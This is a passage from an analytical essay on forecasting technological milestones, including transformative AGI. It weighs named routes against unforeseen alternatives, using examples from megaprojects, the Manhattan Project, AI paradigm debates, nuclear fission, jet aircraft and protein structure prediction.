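| Named route, first estimate | 30% | 60% |
| Named route, allowing for obstacles | 20% | 45% |
| All routes, if the obstacles don't affect r | 28% | 60% |
| All routes, if the obstacles also halve r | 24% | 52% |

A forecaster who had ignored both obstacles and alternatives would be almost right, by luck, if the obstacles affect only the named route. If the obstacles also halve r, her forecast would be six points too high for year 10 and eight points too high for year 30.

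### What plans leave out

There is good evidence that people leave obstacles out of their plans. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 psychology students how long they would take to finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days, or 49 days if everything went as badly as it possibly could. They took 55.5 days on average, longer than even their average worst-case prediction, and only about 30% finished in the time they had predicted.

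The students knew about delays in general. *Backward planning*, a later paper on the same bias, notes that people underestimate how long a task will take even when they know that similar tasks took longer. According to Buehler and colleagues, people imagine the steps of their plan instead of consulting their experience, and they explain past delays in ways that make them seem irrelevant to the new task.

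But the participants underestimated completion times only for their own work. A forecaster is usually predicting other people's work, so she may not share the bias. Her estimate of p can still be biased if she bases it on a company's roadmap, because the people who wrote the roadmap were predicting their own work.

Large projects also tend not to go as planned. *Why do large projects go over budget?*, in strategy+business, describes planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg's database of more than 16,000 projects in 136 countries. Of these projects, 91.5% went over budget, over schedule or both. The Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026) reports that only about 0.5% of a larger set met their budget, schedule and promised benefits.

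A forecaster can't turn the 91.5% into a correction to p, because it shows how often projects missed their plans, not by how much. A two-year delay hardly matters if the plan left ten years to spare. The students, however, took 1.64 times as long as they had predicted. If a named route with a success rate of 3% a year were slowed by the same factor, its probability of success would fall from 26% to 17% by year 10 and from 59% to 42% by year 30. These cuts are similar to those in the running example, but a thesis is a poor model for a research program because students know that a thesis can be finished, while a new technology may never work.

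Forecasters can also set p too high because of how they choose the named route. Flyvbjerg (2014), in *What you Should Know about Megaprojects and Why*, describes a "survival of the unfittest" among large projects. The more planners underestimate a project's costs, the better it looks on paper and the more likely it is to win approval. Similarly, a forecaster who examines several routes and names the one that seems fastest tends to pick one whose prospects she has overestimated, even if her estimates are right on average.

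In 1967 the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people underestimate both the difficulties of a project and their own ability to solve them, so they start projects they would otherwise have avoided and then often find a way through. In one of his cases, a paper mill in what is now Bangladesh relied on nearby bamboo forests, which flowered and died soon after the mill opened. The managers found bamboo elsewhere and began looking for other crops to replace it.

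Hirschman's argument is close to the claim that unknown routes cancel unknown obstacles. Flyvbjerg rejects it as unfounded, and the record of large projects supports him. A Cato Institute article estimates that only about one in ten megaprojects delivers the benefits its planners promised, and that share should be much higher if people usually found ways to make up for the difficulties. However, a project is usually committed to one design and one site, which leaves less room for recovery than a milestone that anyone may reach by any method.

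### Routes that share a precondition

The Cato Institute article also estimates that one megaproject in ten is on budget and one in ten is on schedule. It multiplies these figures by its figure for benefits and concludes that one project in a thousand succeeds on all three. This assumes that the three outcomes are independent. The Project Management Institute's figure is about one in 200, five times as many. The comparison is rough because the two sets of projects differ, but projects that go well in one respect probably tend to go well in others. Routes to a milestone can also tend to fail together, in which case having more of them helps less than it would if they failed independently.

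Five independent routes with a 10% chance each give a total of 41%. Suppose instead that all five need the same precondition, which has a 25% chance of being met, and that each then has a 40% chance of success. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, because 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10. But the chance that at least one succeeds is now

0.25 × (1 − 0.60⁵) = 23%

If the first of the five is the named route, r falls from 34% to 14.5%. The total can never exceed 25%, however many routes there are:

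| Number of routes, each with a 10% chance | Independent | All need the precondition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 16% |
| 5 | 41% | 23% |
| 10 | 65% | 24.8% |
| 20 | 88% | 25% |

With five such routes already counted, 15 more would add about two percentage points. A single route with a 10% chance of success that did not need the precondition would add almost eight. So the probability a forecaster sets aside for unnamed routes should depend less on how many there might be than on whether any of them would avoid the obstacle that blocks the rest.

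She can look for shared obstacles by listing what each known route requires and checking which requirements recur. In nuclear fusion, for instance, every design has to keep its fuel hot and dense enough for long enough. She can't list the requirements of a route nobody has conceived, but she can ask whether an obstacle comes from the milestone itself or only from the methods people have tried. Breaking RSA-2048 with a quantum computer requires low error rates, for example, but a fast enough factoring method for ordinary computers would break it without a quantum computer. Most experts doubt that anyone will find such a method, but nobody has proved that none exists.

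### The economics of parallel research

Economists have studied when it is worth pursuing several routes at once. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Economics of Parallel Research and Development Efforts* (1961), Richard Nelson pointed out that early estimates of a design's cost and performance are often badly wrong, while early development is cheap compared with later stages. A sponsor can therefore start several designs and pay to continue only the one that does best early on. This is most valuable when the designs' results could differ widely.

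Suppose each of several designs would take 20 years on average, with a standard deviation of four years, and that the times follow a bell curve. If the designs are independent, the faster of two would finish after 17.7 years on average and the fastest of five after 15.3. If three quarters of the variance comes from causes common to all the designs, the fastest of five would finish after 17.7 years, so running five related designs saves about as much time as running two independent ones.

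Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin showed in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (1987) that competing firms tend to choose projects that are too similar. In an invented example, two laboratories use the same approach, which has a 30% chance of working for both and otherwise fails for both. They split the prize if both succeed, so each can expect 15% of it. If one laboratory switched to an unrelated approach with a 15% chance of success, the chance that somebody succeeds would rise from 30% to 40.5%. But the switch would lower that laboratory's expected share of the prize to 12.75% and raise its rival's to 27.75%, so it keeps the original approach.

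This weakens the argument that a crowded field makes r large. Ten competing companies may all be working on one route, so the forecaster should count routes instead of companies. It also qualifies Yudkowsky's claim that researchers have a motive to find a faster method. They have that motive only if the new method looks promising enough to make up for leaving the one everyone else is using.

A government that benefits whichever route succeeds has no such reason to choose the same route as everyone else. In May 1942 the leaders of the American atomic bomb program could not tell which of five methods would produce the material for a bomb, so they recommended pursuing all five. Three of them enriched uranium, increasing the share of uranium-235, the 0.7% of natural uranium that is useful in a bomb. One used centrifuges, one forced uranium gas through a porous barrier, and one separated the atoms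 with magnets. The other two made plutonium in reactors. The Manhattan Project, the army program that took over the work, dropped the centrifuges within months and later added thermal diffusion, which enriches uranium using a difference in temperature.

Each method had its own problems. The magnets at the electromagnetic plant short-circuited in 1943, and the army had to send them back for rebuilding. The gas plant went without a satisfactory barrier for much of the war. Each of these problems affected only one route, so parallel work protected well against them. Parallel work would not have helped if a bomb had needed tons of uranium-235 instead of tens of kilograms, because every way of enriching uranium would then have been too slow.

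In 1945 the engineers ran the three enrichment plants in sequence. Thermal diffusion raised the share of uranium-235 to a little under 0.9%, the gas plant raised it to several percent, and the electromagnetic plant finished the enrichment. Probably no single plant could have supplied the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb by August. A forecaster who had given each plant a separate probability of success would have missed the possibility of combining them. To include it in the identity, she would have to count the combination as a route.

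The Manhattan Project is a favorable case, because it succeeded and had an unusual amount of money. The gas and electromagnetic plants cost about half a billion dollars each, out of roughly two billion for the whole project. Few sponsors can afford to build several full-sized plants before they know which will work.

### What the failure of the named route implies

To estimate r, the forecaster has to imagine that the named route has failed and consider what she would infer from that. The failure might be evidence that the problem is harder than she thought.

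Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the problem is easy or hard. If it is easy, the named route has a 50% chance by year 10 and the other routes together have 18%. If it is hard, the figures are 10% and 2%. On average, p is 30% and the other routes have 10%, as in the running example. But the named route fails in half of the easy futures and nine tenths of the hard ones, so its failure lowers the probability that the problem is easy from 50% to 35.7%. The chance for the other routes is then

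0.357 × 18% + 0.643 × 2% = 7.7%

So r is 7.7%, not 10%, and the all-route forecast is 35.4% instead of 37%.

The failure could also free money and people for the other routes. If this doubled their chances in both cases, r would be 15.4% and the forecast 40.8%. But in the identity, a route has failed if it hasn't reached the milestone by the deadline. In year 10, it may be two years from success and still have all its staff. Its failure helps the other routes only if its backers give up early enough for one of them to succeed by the deadline.

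How much a forecaster can learn from the failure also depends on its cause. In October 2023 a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended the company's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business the following year. Cruise's rival Waymo, which used broadly similar technology, kept running and expanded to more cities. Much of the trouble was peculiar to Cruise, so its collapse didn't show that driverless taxis were too hard. A forecaster who expects obstacles of that kind should lower p but needn't lower r much.

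### Ten steps to transformative AGI

A forecaster can try to avoid the whole problem by listing what every route would need. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, did this for AI that could perform nearly all valuable work for $25 an hour or less. They named ten things that would have to happen and estimated the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

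| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI systems can learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running one costs less than $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not prevent it | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay, for example by warning people to slow down | 90% |
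| Wars do not prevent it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not prevent it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not prevent it | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave the same milestone a 41% chance by 2100, so they thought it was possible but would probably come late.

They expected readers to suspect a trick, and agreed that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low number. Their defence was that the steps are generic, so they had overlooked no parallel paths. The first step requires a suitable algorithm of any kind, so the 60% would already include a new paradigm. Their one firm assumption about technology is that the AI would run on semiconductor chips from expensive factories. They also compared the future to a forest that may hide both paths and obstacles.

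The defence works for the first step but less well for some of the others. An efficient enough algorithm might not need massive growth in chip production, and a system that learned from very few examples might not need a new way to speed up its training. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected in the online discussion that such steps are not separate requirements, because better algorithms can make up for a shortage of computing power and vice versa. He compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities will be above average by requiring all five to be above average. For independent quantities with symmetrical distributions, that gives 1 in 32, but the right answer is 1 in 2.

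Sanders replied that the probabilities were conditional, so multiplying them did not assume independence. Christiano answered that this did not help, and he was right in general. Multiplying conditional probabilities correctly gives the chance that all ten things happen, but that is the chance of reaching the milestone only if all ten are necessary. The objection is weaker against the 16%, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had calculated that figure from a wide range of possible computing needs, including some far below their estimate for the brain. This made some allowance for unexpectedly efficient methods.

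Half of the list covers things that might go wrong, but there is no corresponding list of things that might go unexpectedly well. One commenter proposed adding an international race to build AGI, an expensive AGI that made key scientific breakthroughs, and an economic boom that greatly increased investment. He gave each a 5% chance of putting the world back on track if it would otherwise miss the date. Together they have a 14% chance, which raises the forecast from 0.4% to about 14%. At 1% each, the forecast rises to about 3%. The arithmetic is the same as in the identity, where the answer depends almost entirely on r when p is small. Sanders called the addition "very reasonable" and accepted that it led to much higher numbers.

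The commenter also saw why the two lists might not be symmetrical. If the first five steps have only a 1% chance of all happening by 2043, most of the futures that miss the date miss it by decades, and a boom would have to speed up progress a great deal to make up the difference. It is much easier to delay a future past 2043 if it would only just have met the date.

Multiplying the probabilities may also count some obstacles more than once. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used the slow progress of self-driving cars as evidence that AI systems learn slowly from the real world, which supports their 40%. They also believed that suitable algorithms did not yet exist and that computing was too expensive. A critic pointed out that either problem alone could explain the trouble with cars. Another noted that if the world had massively expanded chip production, an invasion of Taiwan, where nearly all advanced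 AI chips were made, would do less damage than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders seemed to assume in their 70% for wars. Sanders called this a great criticism and said that they might have relied too much on where the factories were in 2023.

Still, self-driving cars are a fair example of unforeseen obstacles. One of the critics admitted that in 2017 he had expected the public to be able to hail a driverless taxi in 10 to 20 American cities by mid-2023. The actual number was zero or one, depending on the definition.

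The 0.4% is also low largely because the milestone is strict. Someone interested in very capable AI at any cost, with or without robots, could remove the cost and robot steps and get 4%. Also removing the requirement for growth in chips and electricity gives 9%. Neither change involves a new route. Sanders said that AGI was much more likely by 2043 if it didn't have to do nearly all work cheaply.

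It is too early to say whether the forecast was right, and a 0.4% forecast will look correct until shortly before the milestone arrives. But METR's time horizons show that AI software has improved quickly since June 2023, when GPT-4 was the best public model. In 2025 Greenblatt expected models to complete two-week tasks with 50% reliability by around the start of 2028. This is a reason to raise the first probability on the list and perhaps the second. It matters less for the steps involving robots, factories or wars. Even if the first three steps were certain, the remaining seven would limit the overall probability to 10.4%.

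She can get past that limit only by deciding that progress in AI would change the later steps as well. Sanders and Christiano agreed that their main disagreement was about how much AI would speed up its own development. Sanders expected that automating half of a laboratory's work would help without being "path-breaking", because researchers would still have to wait for experiments and computing power. METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly with the help of AI. This supports Christiano's side, although Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence before publication. Doubling the speed of research also doesn't double the speed of building a chip factory, and for a milestone that includes nearly all physical work, construction time could be an obstacle on every route.

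## How long an undiscovered route would need

Every route takes time for experiments and factories, but work on an undiscovered route cannot start until someone finds it. Researchers then have to make it work and scale it up to the size the milestone requires. The lead time is the number of years between the discovery and the milestone. A route with a long lead time can be too slow to affect a ten-year forecast and still have a sizeable chance of reaching the milestone within thirty years.

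### Lead time and the deadline

Suppose researchers discover new routes that would reach the milestone at a constant rate of d a year, and that each needs L years of development. To succeed by year T, a route has to be discovered by year T − L, so its contribution is

r(T) = 1 − e^(−d(T − L))

when T is greater than L, and zero otherwise. With a discovery rate of 1% a year and a lead time of eight years, only discoveries in the first two years can help by year 10, which makes r 2.0%. By year 30, discoveries in the first 22 years can help, and r is 19.7%. The deadline is three times as far away, but r is ten times as large.

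The table applies this to the running example, in which p is 30% by year 10 and 60% by year 30.

| Lead time | r by year 10 | All-route forecast | r by year 30 | All-route forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 0% | 30% | 13.9% | 65.6% |
| 8 years | 2.0% | 31.4% | 19.7% | 67.9% |
| 5 years | 4.9% | 33.4% | 22.1% | 68.8% |
| 2 years | 7.7% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 69.8% |

Cutting the lead time from eight years to two nearly quadruples r by year 10 but raises it by only about a quarter by year 30. Forecasters who assume different lead times should therefore differ mainly in their near-term forecasts.

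Uncertainty about the lead time also raises r in the near term. If the lead time is equally likely to be 2 or 14 years, the average is still 8, but r by year 10 is 3.8%, compared with 2.0% for a fixed 8 years. A route that misses the deadline adds nothing to r, however late it is, so the slow routes can't cancel out the gain from the fast ones.

### From doubts about language models to a late date

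In *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) argued that large language models learn too inefficiently to become AGI and that scaling them up won't fix this. Bouchard expected a better paradigm to come eventually, but thought nobody could predict when. Even if somebody discovered it soon, Bouchard thought it extremely unlikely to go from conception to a working AGI within seven years. Bouchard put the chance of AGI by 2032 well below 0.1%.

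If the doubts about language models are right, p is close to zero and the forecast depends on r. To keep r within Bouchard's limit, a forecaster has to be almost certain about the lead time. Suppose she puts discovery at 1% a year and allows a 10% chance that the lead time is three years. Even if she assumes that it is otherwise at least seven years, r after seven years is 0.10 × (1 − e^(−0.04)), or 0.4%, which is four times the limit.

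In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander asks how new the paradigm behind AGI would have to be. He lists six landmarks on the way to today's chatbots: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (a network with several layers) in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer design behind language models in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and models that reason step by step in 2024. He treats each as a point where the route to AGI could branch off. Neither Yann LeCun nor Gary Marcus places that branch as far back as the 1950s. LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, expects AGI to use deep learning but not language models. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, expects it to combine deep learning with something else.

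Alexander then applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. Language models are nine years old, so the median wait for an equally large advance is another nine years. For an advance as large as deep learning, it is 16. His figures fit the formula t/(a + t) for the chance of another such advance within t years, where a is the number of years since the last one. This gives a 25% chance within three years for the smaller advance and within about five for the larger. Alexander notes that this is about as long as people who trust language models expect AGI to take, but he is comparing the time needed for a 25% chance of an advance with what is presumably their middle estimate for AGI.

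His list also implies average rates. The table dates the first landmark to 1955, counts the later ones up to 2026, and treats older branching points as larger advances.

| Size of advance | Later landmarks | Average rate | Chance within 10 years at that rate | Chance by Lindy's Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any on the list | 5 | 7.0% a year | 51% | 83% |
| At least as large as language models | 3 | 4.2% | 34% | 53% |
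| At least as large as deep learning | 2 | 2.8% | 25% | 38% |

Lindy's Law gives higher figures because the recent landmarks are close together, but it works badly just after a discovery. In 1968, a year after the multi-layer perceptron, it would have given only a 2% chance that the next landmark would come in 2010 or later, rising to 23% by 1977. Alexander expects the next advance to come sooner than Lindy's Law predicts, because the number of AI researchers has grown very quickly and AI systems will soon add to it. If the remaining ideas are harder to find, that could offset the growth.

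The average rates are no more reliable, because Alexander chose the landmarks after he knew what they had led to. The list omits backpropagation, the standard way to work out how each connection in a network should change, which Bouchard dates to 1970. Adding it would raise the rate in the first row to 8.5% and shorten the longest gap. The list also omits methods that once looked promising but led elsewhere. If the skeptics are right, none of the six landmarks was enough to reach AGI, so there is little reason to assume that the seventh will be.

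These rates cover only discovery, so the forecaster must also allow for development time. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but Alexander says most of that time went on scaling up, and the companies now have the computing power to train a new kind of model at the scale of the human brain. If development takes five years, Lindy's Law gives a 24% chance that an advance as large as deep learning will arrive and mature within ten years. If it takes one year, the chance is 36%. If only one in five such advances were enough for AGI, r would be about 5% or 7%, respectively.

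Alexander also argues that AI companies won't risk a new paradigm while language models still improve with scale. If the models stop improving, he expects a few months of confusion while the companies try the proposals they already have, and then progress at the old rate. That delay would be short, which is hard to reconcile with his estimate from Lindy's Law. Companies that neglect alternatives until they need them will have less developed proposals to try. Bouchard similarly points out that AI research outside the mainstream gets little funding.

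### Byrnes's brain-like paradigm

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, agrees that language models will never become AGI. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he argues that most of human intelligence comes from the cortex, which runs more or less one learning algorithm across about 100 million similar units. The design has to fit in the genome, so it can't be extremely complicated, yet people have used it to invent farming, science and computers. Nobody knows how the algorithm works. In his view, this shows that at least one far more powerful learning method is still undiscovered. He guesses such a method could reach human level on a single gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computation that developers used to train language models in 2022.

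Byrnes expects development to be very quick once the method does anything impressive. He guesses that getting from there to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research, over no more than about two years. Language models became useful early because they imitate human writing, but he thinks imitation also limits them. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, so most of the difficulty would come before anyone noticed the system. He compares this to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that taught itself board games, which needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human but little more to go far beyond it.

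A long reply to the post disputes this, arguing that someone would first build a less efficient version, probably on a large cluster and perhaps combined with language models. They would use it to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The reply estimates that AlphaZero would need 30 to 300 times more computation to go from skilled to strongly superhuman play. As an example of a simple idea that took a long time to develop, it notes that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet researchers needed many years to get from that core to current systems.

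Byrnes says the new paradigm will "probably" take 5 to 25 years and that nobody knows, so even on his own assumptions he does not predict a particularly early date. Knowing that the final stage is short does not help a forecaster estimate when the discovery will come. If she took the midpoint of 15 years as a median and allowed one year for development, she would need a discovery rate of about 5% a year. That is five times the rate in the first table, and it would make r 36% by year 10.

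One critic saw no compelling reason to expect such a discovery within five or ten years, since neuroscientists have long studied the brain without finding its central algorithm. Someone replied that experiments on the right scale have only recently become affordable. A training run with roughly as much computation as a brain performs in a lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would probably cost $30,000 five years later. This is a better argument than the brain's existence, because the brain was just as good a model in 1970. The person who replied put the chance of AGI within a decade at about 20% if progress in language models stalled. That is a direct estimate of r, and with a five-year lead time it implies a discovery rate of 4.5% a year.

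### When the clock starts

In October 2025 Byrnes and Bouchard argued about how long a paradigm takes to develop. Byrnes pointed out that hardly anyone took language models seriously in 2018, and that seven years later they could solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. He thought the estimated chance of a new paradigm going from obscure papers to AGI within seven years should start at around 50%. Bouchard replied that language models had not reached AGI in those seven years, and that even among people who expected them to, most thought it would take another two to seven years, for a total of 9 to 14. Choosing a different start and finish can give a much longer time, such as the 42 years from backpropagation to AlexNet, the image-recognition network that made deep learning popular in 2012.

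Bouchard then cited a program already under way, LeCun's plan for human-level AI. LeCun published it in 2022 and said in 2024 that it would take at least a decade and probably much longer. Bouchard counted from publication, which makes the lead time at least 12 years. Byrnes counted from when a program becomes impressive enough for people to feel that AGI is close, and he expected 0 to 2 years from then. His claim covered only the time after a program's last obscure paper, and he agreed that the whole process takes much longer than seven years from the first one.

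Byrnes was asking how much warning people would have, while Bouchard was asking how long the research takes and said that how early to prepare was a separate matter. Both could be right about the same program. For example, it might be obscure for 15 years and then in the news for one year.

A forecaster needs the time left from today. Byrnes suggested that somebody may have discovered the right paradigm ten or more years ago, without anyone else noticing because it doesn't yet do anything impressive. The formula for r excludes this possibility, because it assumes that the search begins now. If researchers have already been discovering routes for a years, where a is no more than the lead time, the formula becomes

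r(T) = 1 − e^(−d(T − L + a))

With a discovery rate of 1% a year and a lead time of eight years, including routes discovered in the previous five years raises r by year 10 from 2.0% to 6.8%. Including the previous eight years raises it to 9.5%, the same as with no lead time, because earlier routes then finish at the rate at which new ones begin.

This applies only to programs whose progress the forecaster can't judge. LeCun's program is a known alternative, and by his own estimate it adds little before the mid-2030s. For obscure programs, the forecaster has to decide whether the lack of visible results is evidence against them. If Byrnes is right, it is weak evidence, because a brain-like program would look unimpressive until shortly before it succeeded. If the long reply is right, partial versions would show results earlier, so the lack of results now would be a better reason to keep r low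 for the next few years.

The two also disagreed about whether existing tools would shorten development. Byrnes argued that researchers now have far more computing power, better software and many more experts than in 2018. Another participant, titotal, replied that much of this is tuned to current AI and that a different paradigm would probably have other bottlenecks. Byrnes accepted that only some of it would carry over, but noted that cloud-computing tools from the early 2010s later helped deep learning. Bouchard agreed about general-purpose tools but doubted that software written for deep learning would help with other approaches. Alexander's short lead time is therefore more plausible for a successor that still uses deep learning than for one that doesn't.

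### AI systems that do research

AI systems could shorten the wait by finding the new method themselves. The 2026 measurements at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that these systems already do a growing share of research work, at least where the task is well specified. But finding a paradigm that nobody has conceived is very different from doing a task specified in advance.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe a loop in which better AI helps researchers improve algorithms, and better algorithms produce better AI. They calculate that, for this loop to keep accelerating without more staff or chips, each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, would have to make AI research roughly 15% more productive or better. They estimate that the increase has been about 9% per point since coding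 agents appeared, which is too low but rising. They stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain.

Cunningham and colleagues' model also explains why faster research may not bring a new paradigm closer. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a trained model run more efficiently, and less with new architectures. They reason from first principles and call for data on which kinds of algorithm benefit most. A new paradigm is presumably among the hardest things to check, because a method can look good in a small experiment and fail at scale.

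Suppose training depends on two processes that each use half the computation, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. Training then needs 55% as much computation as before, so it becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Further improvements to that process can't more than double the original efficiency of training while the other process stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. A forecaster who saw one might raise her estimate of the discovery rate even though only the easier half of the named route had sped up.

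New ideas also need experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and the rest on final training runs. If AI systems produce many more ideas but the supply of computing power grows slowly, most of the ideas will have to wait to be tested. An attempt to measure how far extra researchers can make up for fewer experiments was inconclusive.

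AI may therefore shorten development more than it speeds up discovery, since much of development is writing, testing and tuning code. The next table shows how shorter development and faster discovery would each change the example with a 1% discovery rate and an eight-year lead time, if AI began helping immediately.

| Effect of AI on research | r by year 10 | r by year 30 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 19.7% |
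| Lead time falls from 8 years to 5 | 4.9% | 22.1% |
| Discovery rate doubles | 3.9% | 35.6% |
| Both | 9.5% | 39.3% |

The shorter lead time makes slightly more difference than the faster discovery rate by year 10, but much less by year 30. If AI systems could not help with discovery until year 5 and the lead time were five years or more, doubling the discovery rate would add nothing by year 10.

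Byrnes doubts that language models will discover his paradigm. He expects them to help researchers as search engines and programming tools have, without becoming researchers themselves. Someone who expects more from them would have to explain how they could progress far enough to find a new route and still fail to reach the milestone, since r covers only the futures in which they have failed. One critic of Byrnes observed that language models would presumably have to surpass human researchers before they could invent something better, and a model that could do that might already be close to AGI.

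If a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that language models will become good enough to double the discovery rate, she can average the first and third rows of the table, which gives an r of 27.7% by year 30. But if language models haven't reached AGI by then, they are also less likely to have become good researchers. If that lowers the 50% to 25%, r is 23.7%. She should also check whether her p already assumes that AI will speed up its own development. If a language model designs a successor that reaches AGI, she can count that success under the named route or the others, but not both.

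## How past technological milestones were reached

The discovery rates of 1% to 5% a year in the previous calculations are assumptions. A forecaster could choose better rates if she knew how often past milestones were reached by a route that forecasters had left out, and whether they were reached early as a result. The table compares forecasts of four milestones with what happened.

| Milestone | Forecast | Route the forecaster had in mind | Route that succeeded |
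|---|---|---|---|
| Useful energy from atomic nuclei | 1933: not a realistic prospect | Firing protons at atoms | Nuclear fission: first reactor 1942, first electricity 1951 |
| Aircraft speeds beyond the reach of propellers | 1923: jets can't compete at the speeds in prospect | Propellers, or a jet with a piston engine inside | Turbojets: first flight 1939, official speed record 1945 |
| Predicting a protein's shape from its sequence | 1999: a suitable computer in about five years | Simulating the forces between atoms | Deep learning, 2020 |
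| More energy from fusion than the fuel target receives | 1955: controlled fusion within two decades | None specified | Lasers, 2022 |

### Nuclear energy

In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford told a scientific meeting in Leicester that it was "moonshine" to expect useful power from changing one kind of atom into another. The year before, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, who worked in his laboratory, had fired protons at lithium and split some of its atoms. Each split released far more energy than the proton carried, but so few protons hit a nucleus that the apparatus used vastly more energy than it released. Rutherford was right about that route, as accelerators of this kind have never produced net energy.

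Leo Szilard, another physicist, read a newspaper report of the speech and soon thought of a different route. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered in 1932, have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If some element emitted two neutrons for each one it absorbed, the reaction would sustain itself. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 without knowing of any element that did this, and the ones he tried failed. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch realized that the uranium nucleus had split. The first reactor ran in Chicago four years later, with wartime funding, and a reactor in Idaho first generated electricity in December 1951.

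Rutherford gave no date, so it is hard to say how early the milestone came. If he meant "not within 20 years," he was wrong if lighting a few bulbs in Idaho counts, but right if the milestone was supplying a public grid, which a Soviet reactor first did in 1954. In either case, p was close to zero and the forecast depended almost entirely on r. Nobody in 1933 could have described fission, but a forecaster could have noticed that physicists had just acquired a new tool and had hardly begun to use it.

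### Aircraft speed

The American government took an early interest in jets because inventors kept proposing them. In *Jet Propulsion for Airplanes* (1923), Buckingham calculated that at 250 miles per hour a jet would burn about four times as much fuel as a propeller for the same useful power. The machinery would also be heavier and much more complicated. He concluded that jets could not compete at the flying speeds then expected, but noted that their disadvantage shrank as speed increased.

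Buckingham's jet used a piston engine to compress the air because he thought the available rotary compressors could not reach a high enough pressure. In 1930 Frank Whittle, a British air force officer, patented a different arrangement, in which the exhaust turns a turbine that drives a rotary compressor. Schubauer (1930), in a thesis at the California Institute of Technology, still cited Buckingham's verdict against simple jets. The first turbojet aircraft flew in Germany in August 1939. Jets were therefore a known route all along, but Buckingham did not have the design that worked.

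The switch away from propellers barely shows in the official airspeed records. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* puts the average gain at 16 miles per hour a year until the mid-1950s. A propeller aircraft set a record of 469 miles per hour in April 1939, and growth at the average rate would have raised that to 573 by November 1945. A British jet reached 606 that month, only two years ahead of the trend. The change looks larger when secret flights are included. A German rocket plane reached about 624 miles per hour in October 1941, seven years ahead of the trend.

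A forecaster of the air speed record in 1939 would have done much better to extend the trend than to study propellers, which lose efficiency as their blade tips approach the speed of sound. No aircraft driven by propellers alone has officially matched the 1945 record. But the forecaster should not have added much for jets, because the trend already came close to their speed. The only jump of more than ten years ahead of the trend came in 1956, when jets had already held the record for more than a decade. The Fairey Delta 2, a British research aircraft, reached 1,132 miles per hour, which put the record 19 years ahead.

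From 1956 to 1965 the air speed record rose by 129 miles per hour a year. At that rate, it would have reached about 3,500 miles per hour by 1976, but the record set that year was 2,193, and it still stands. Jets had a more abrupt effect on land. AI Impacts found that the land speed record rose by 1.8 miles per hour a year before the first jet-powered cars and by 164 a year afterwards. No wheel-driven car has held the land speed record since 1964.

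### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. By the 1970s biologists had good evidence that the sequence of amino acids usually determines the shape, so a computer should be able to work out the shape from the sequence. In December 1999 IBM announced a $100 million project to build a supercomputer, Blue Gene, in about five years and use it to simulate proteins folding. IBM expected that simulating a single protein would take about a year even on that machine. The first Blue Gene became the world's fastest computer in 2004, but simulation did not become the way biologists predicted structures.

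Every two years since 1994, a competition called CASP has tested predictions of protein shapes that experimenters have determined but not yet published. It scores the predictions from 0 to 100, and one that scores about 90 is roughly as good as an experimental result. For the hardest proteins, the best team's median score stayed between about 30 and 40 in the decade up to 2016. DeepMind's AlphaFold, a deep learning system, raised it to just under 60 in 2018, and a redesigned version reached 87 in 2020. The redesigned version's median across all the proteins in the 2020 test was 92. John Moult, who helped to found CASP, said then that he had never expected to see this in his lifetime.

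That remark came after the event, so it is weak evidence of what experts would have forecast. But judging by the scores, a forecaster in 2016 probably had little reason to expect a solution within four years. By 2018 she could have made a better forecast, since another gain of the same size would have brought the score to about 77 in 2020.

Deep learning was also a known route. Researchers had applied neural networks to protein structure since 1988, with modest results for most of that time. A forecaster in 2010 could have listed them among the known alternatives and given them a low probability. But AlphaFold's later version relied on a method, developed in the 2010s, for relating distant parts of a sequence, so whether the forecaster had missed anything depends on how broadly she defined the route.

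Whether an unforeseen route reached the milestone also depends on which milestone is meant. AlphaFold predicts a protein's finished shape but does not show how the chain folds into it, which was the main thing IBM wanted to study. Simulation has shown some of that process. In 2011, a group using a specially built supercomputer reported simulations of 12 small proteins folding.

### Fusion

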